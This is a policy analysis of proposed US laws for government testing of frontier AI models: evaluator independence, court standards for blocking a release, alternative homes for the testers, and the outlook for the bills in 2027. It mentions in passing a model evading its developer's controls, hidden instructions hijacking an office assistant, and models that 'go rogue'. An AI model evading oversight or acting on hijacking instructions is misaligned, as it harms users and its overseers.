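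Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators would certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Bullock predicted that the evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." The rule on payment wouldn't prevent that, because an evaluator could receive its full fee for a harsh report and still lose the client the following year.

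The draft would also make it hard to block a model. Commerce would have to show a federal court a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

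The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the numbers. If a model created a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, 20 times the draft's threshold. But a judge could reasonably find that no particular disaster was imminent.

After Commerce's sudden order in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because a court would at least have asked for evidence. But a rule written to prevent a repeat could also protect a company whose model really was dangerous. Hashim praised the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

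### Other homes for the testers

Moving the testers is a separate decision from giving them power. The table compares NIST with the main alternatives.

| Home | Expertise | Secret work | Hiring | Conflict of mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, as now | Measurement; borrows weapons experts | Depends on partner agencies | Mostly ordinary federal pay | The center also promotes American AI abroad |
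| Separate Commerce agency | Inherits the center's staff, but is further from NIST's scientists | Depends on partner agencies | Depends on what Congress allows | Commerce promotes exports |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons, biology and computing | Has its own secure laboratories | Contractors run most laboratories and set their own pay | The department develops and uses advanced AI |
| National AI Laboratory | Has to recruit from scratch | Has to build or borrow facilities | Flexible if a contractor runs it | Might rely on AI companies for models and computing |
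| Evaluation clearinghouse | Collects other people's | Limited unless agencies share secret results | Needs few people | Depends on what others submit |

According to Bullock, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have moved the center out of NIST but kept it in Commerce. That would put its director closer to the Commerce Secretary and make a regulatory role less awkward, but it would do little for the center's independence. The July version of FRONTIER had the Secretary appoint the new Under Secretary, and a Secretary with that power can usually choose someone more compliant. The center would also risk losing the benefit of NIST's reputation for careful measurement.

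The Energy Department has the strongest claim to testing AI models for weapons risks. An earlier proposal for compulsory testing, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have put the program there, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. But the department has no special advantage in testing whether a hidden instruction can hijack an office assistant or whether a chatbot's safeguards work. Moving all testing there would also mean rebuilding the center's agreements with developers. Paying for more of the national laboratories' time would bring much of the benefit without a move.

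A federally funded National AI Laboratory might eventually offer researchers better pay and more freedom than either department. But it would take years to build, and in the meantime it would compete with the center for the same few people. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an evaluation clearinghouse, which would be cheaper and could help testers share methods and avoid duplicating work. It couldn't replace the center, because somebody would still have to get access to unreleased models and test them.

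### Would compulsion cost the center its access?

Supporters of voluntary testing worry that the center would lose companies' trust if it gained regulatory power. An engineer who suspects a flaw can mention it to a government tester without risking the product launch. If the same tester could block the release, the company's lawyers would probably want to review every conversation. The bar on regulation in H.R. 9363 addresses this worry.

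Losing developers' voluntary cooperation would be a real drawback of mandatory testing, because a law can force a company to hand over a model but can't make its engineers candid. Other industries are regulated despite this drawback. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps inspectors at power plants who can do their work whether or not the operator likes them. But those inspectors have decades of engineering rules to apply, while AI testers still depend on developers to explain how a new model works.

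A company may already feel that it can't refuse the center access, because the center belongs to the department that shut off Anthropic's models in June. That would weaken the worry, which also depends on access being truly voluntary now.

Defenders of compulsory testing point out that a company can withdraw voluntary access when it matters most. The 2024 agreements have lasted, so the greater danger is that one developer will leave, rather than all of them. A developer with a dangerous model and a rival about to release has the most to lose from a long test, and nothing in the published terms stops it from offering less time or none. A large developer can also stay out, and Meta hadn't signed an agreement with the center by May.

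Congress could reduce the loss of trust by separating the tester from the regulator. The center would continue its voluntary research and develop methods, while another Commerce office ran compulsory tests and decided what to block. Obernolte's bill and the July version of FRONTIER would together have produced something close to this. The two offices would need firm rules about sharing information. If the center found that a model was about to help someone build a weapon, it should be allowed to tell the regulating office.

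Other critics don't want the federal government to do more in either form. The Washington Examiner reported that industry groups were among those who opposed the June draft, and Axios wrote that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. Some who accept a limited role for government are also skeptical of detailed rules. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the nonprofit Fathom, argued in an endorsement of FRONTIER carried by Capitol Releases that trying to "write the perfect rules" and freeze them in place would fail, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law.

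The critics' best evidence is the government's own conduct in 2026, especially its secret review framework and its unexplained export order against Anthropic. Giving the same officials formal power to block releases could make favoritism easier. But the export order showed that they can already stop a model, with no public standard for doing so, and doing nothing would leave that power in place. A statute that required evidence, written reasons and a prompt appeal could protect companies better than the current system does.

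### What happens in January 2027

Every bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including MONITOR, H.R. 9363 and the July version of FRONTIER. Members can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and starts again in committee. The Science Committee's 29-to-0 vote for H.R. 9363 would be useful evidence of support, but the committee would have to vote again. SAFE was still a discussion draft in early December, so its sponsors would have to introduce it for the first time.

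As of September, the July version of FRONTIER was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and the Science Committee also had jurisdiction over parts of it. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue," as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Some Democrats feared at the time that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new Congress began.

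Democrats will control Congress from January, which gives Schiff, Trahan and Beyer a better chance of hearings and votes. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers, which would require far more Republican support than the one sponsor in the House.

States may act first. A report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended in November that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, according to Hashim and colleagues. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, said he would start working on the recommendations with the legislature in January. California could compel developers to cooperate, which the center can't do. But the state has no equivalent of the National Security Agency or the nuclear weapons laboratories,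 so its testers would need federal help to judge some of the most serious risks.
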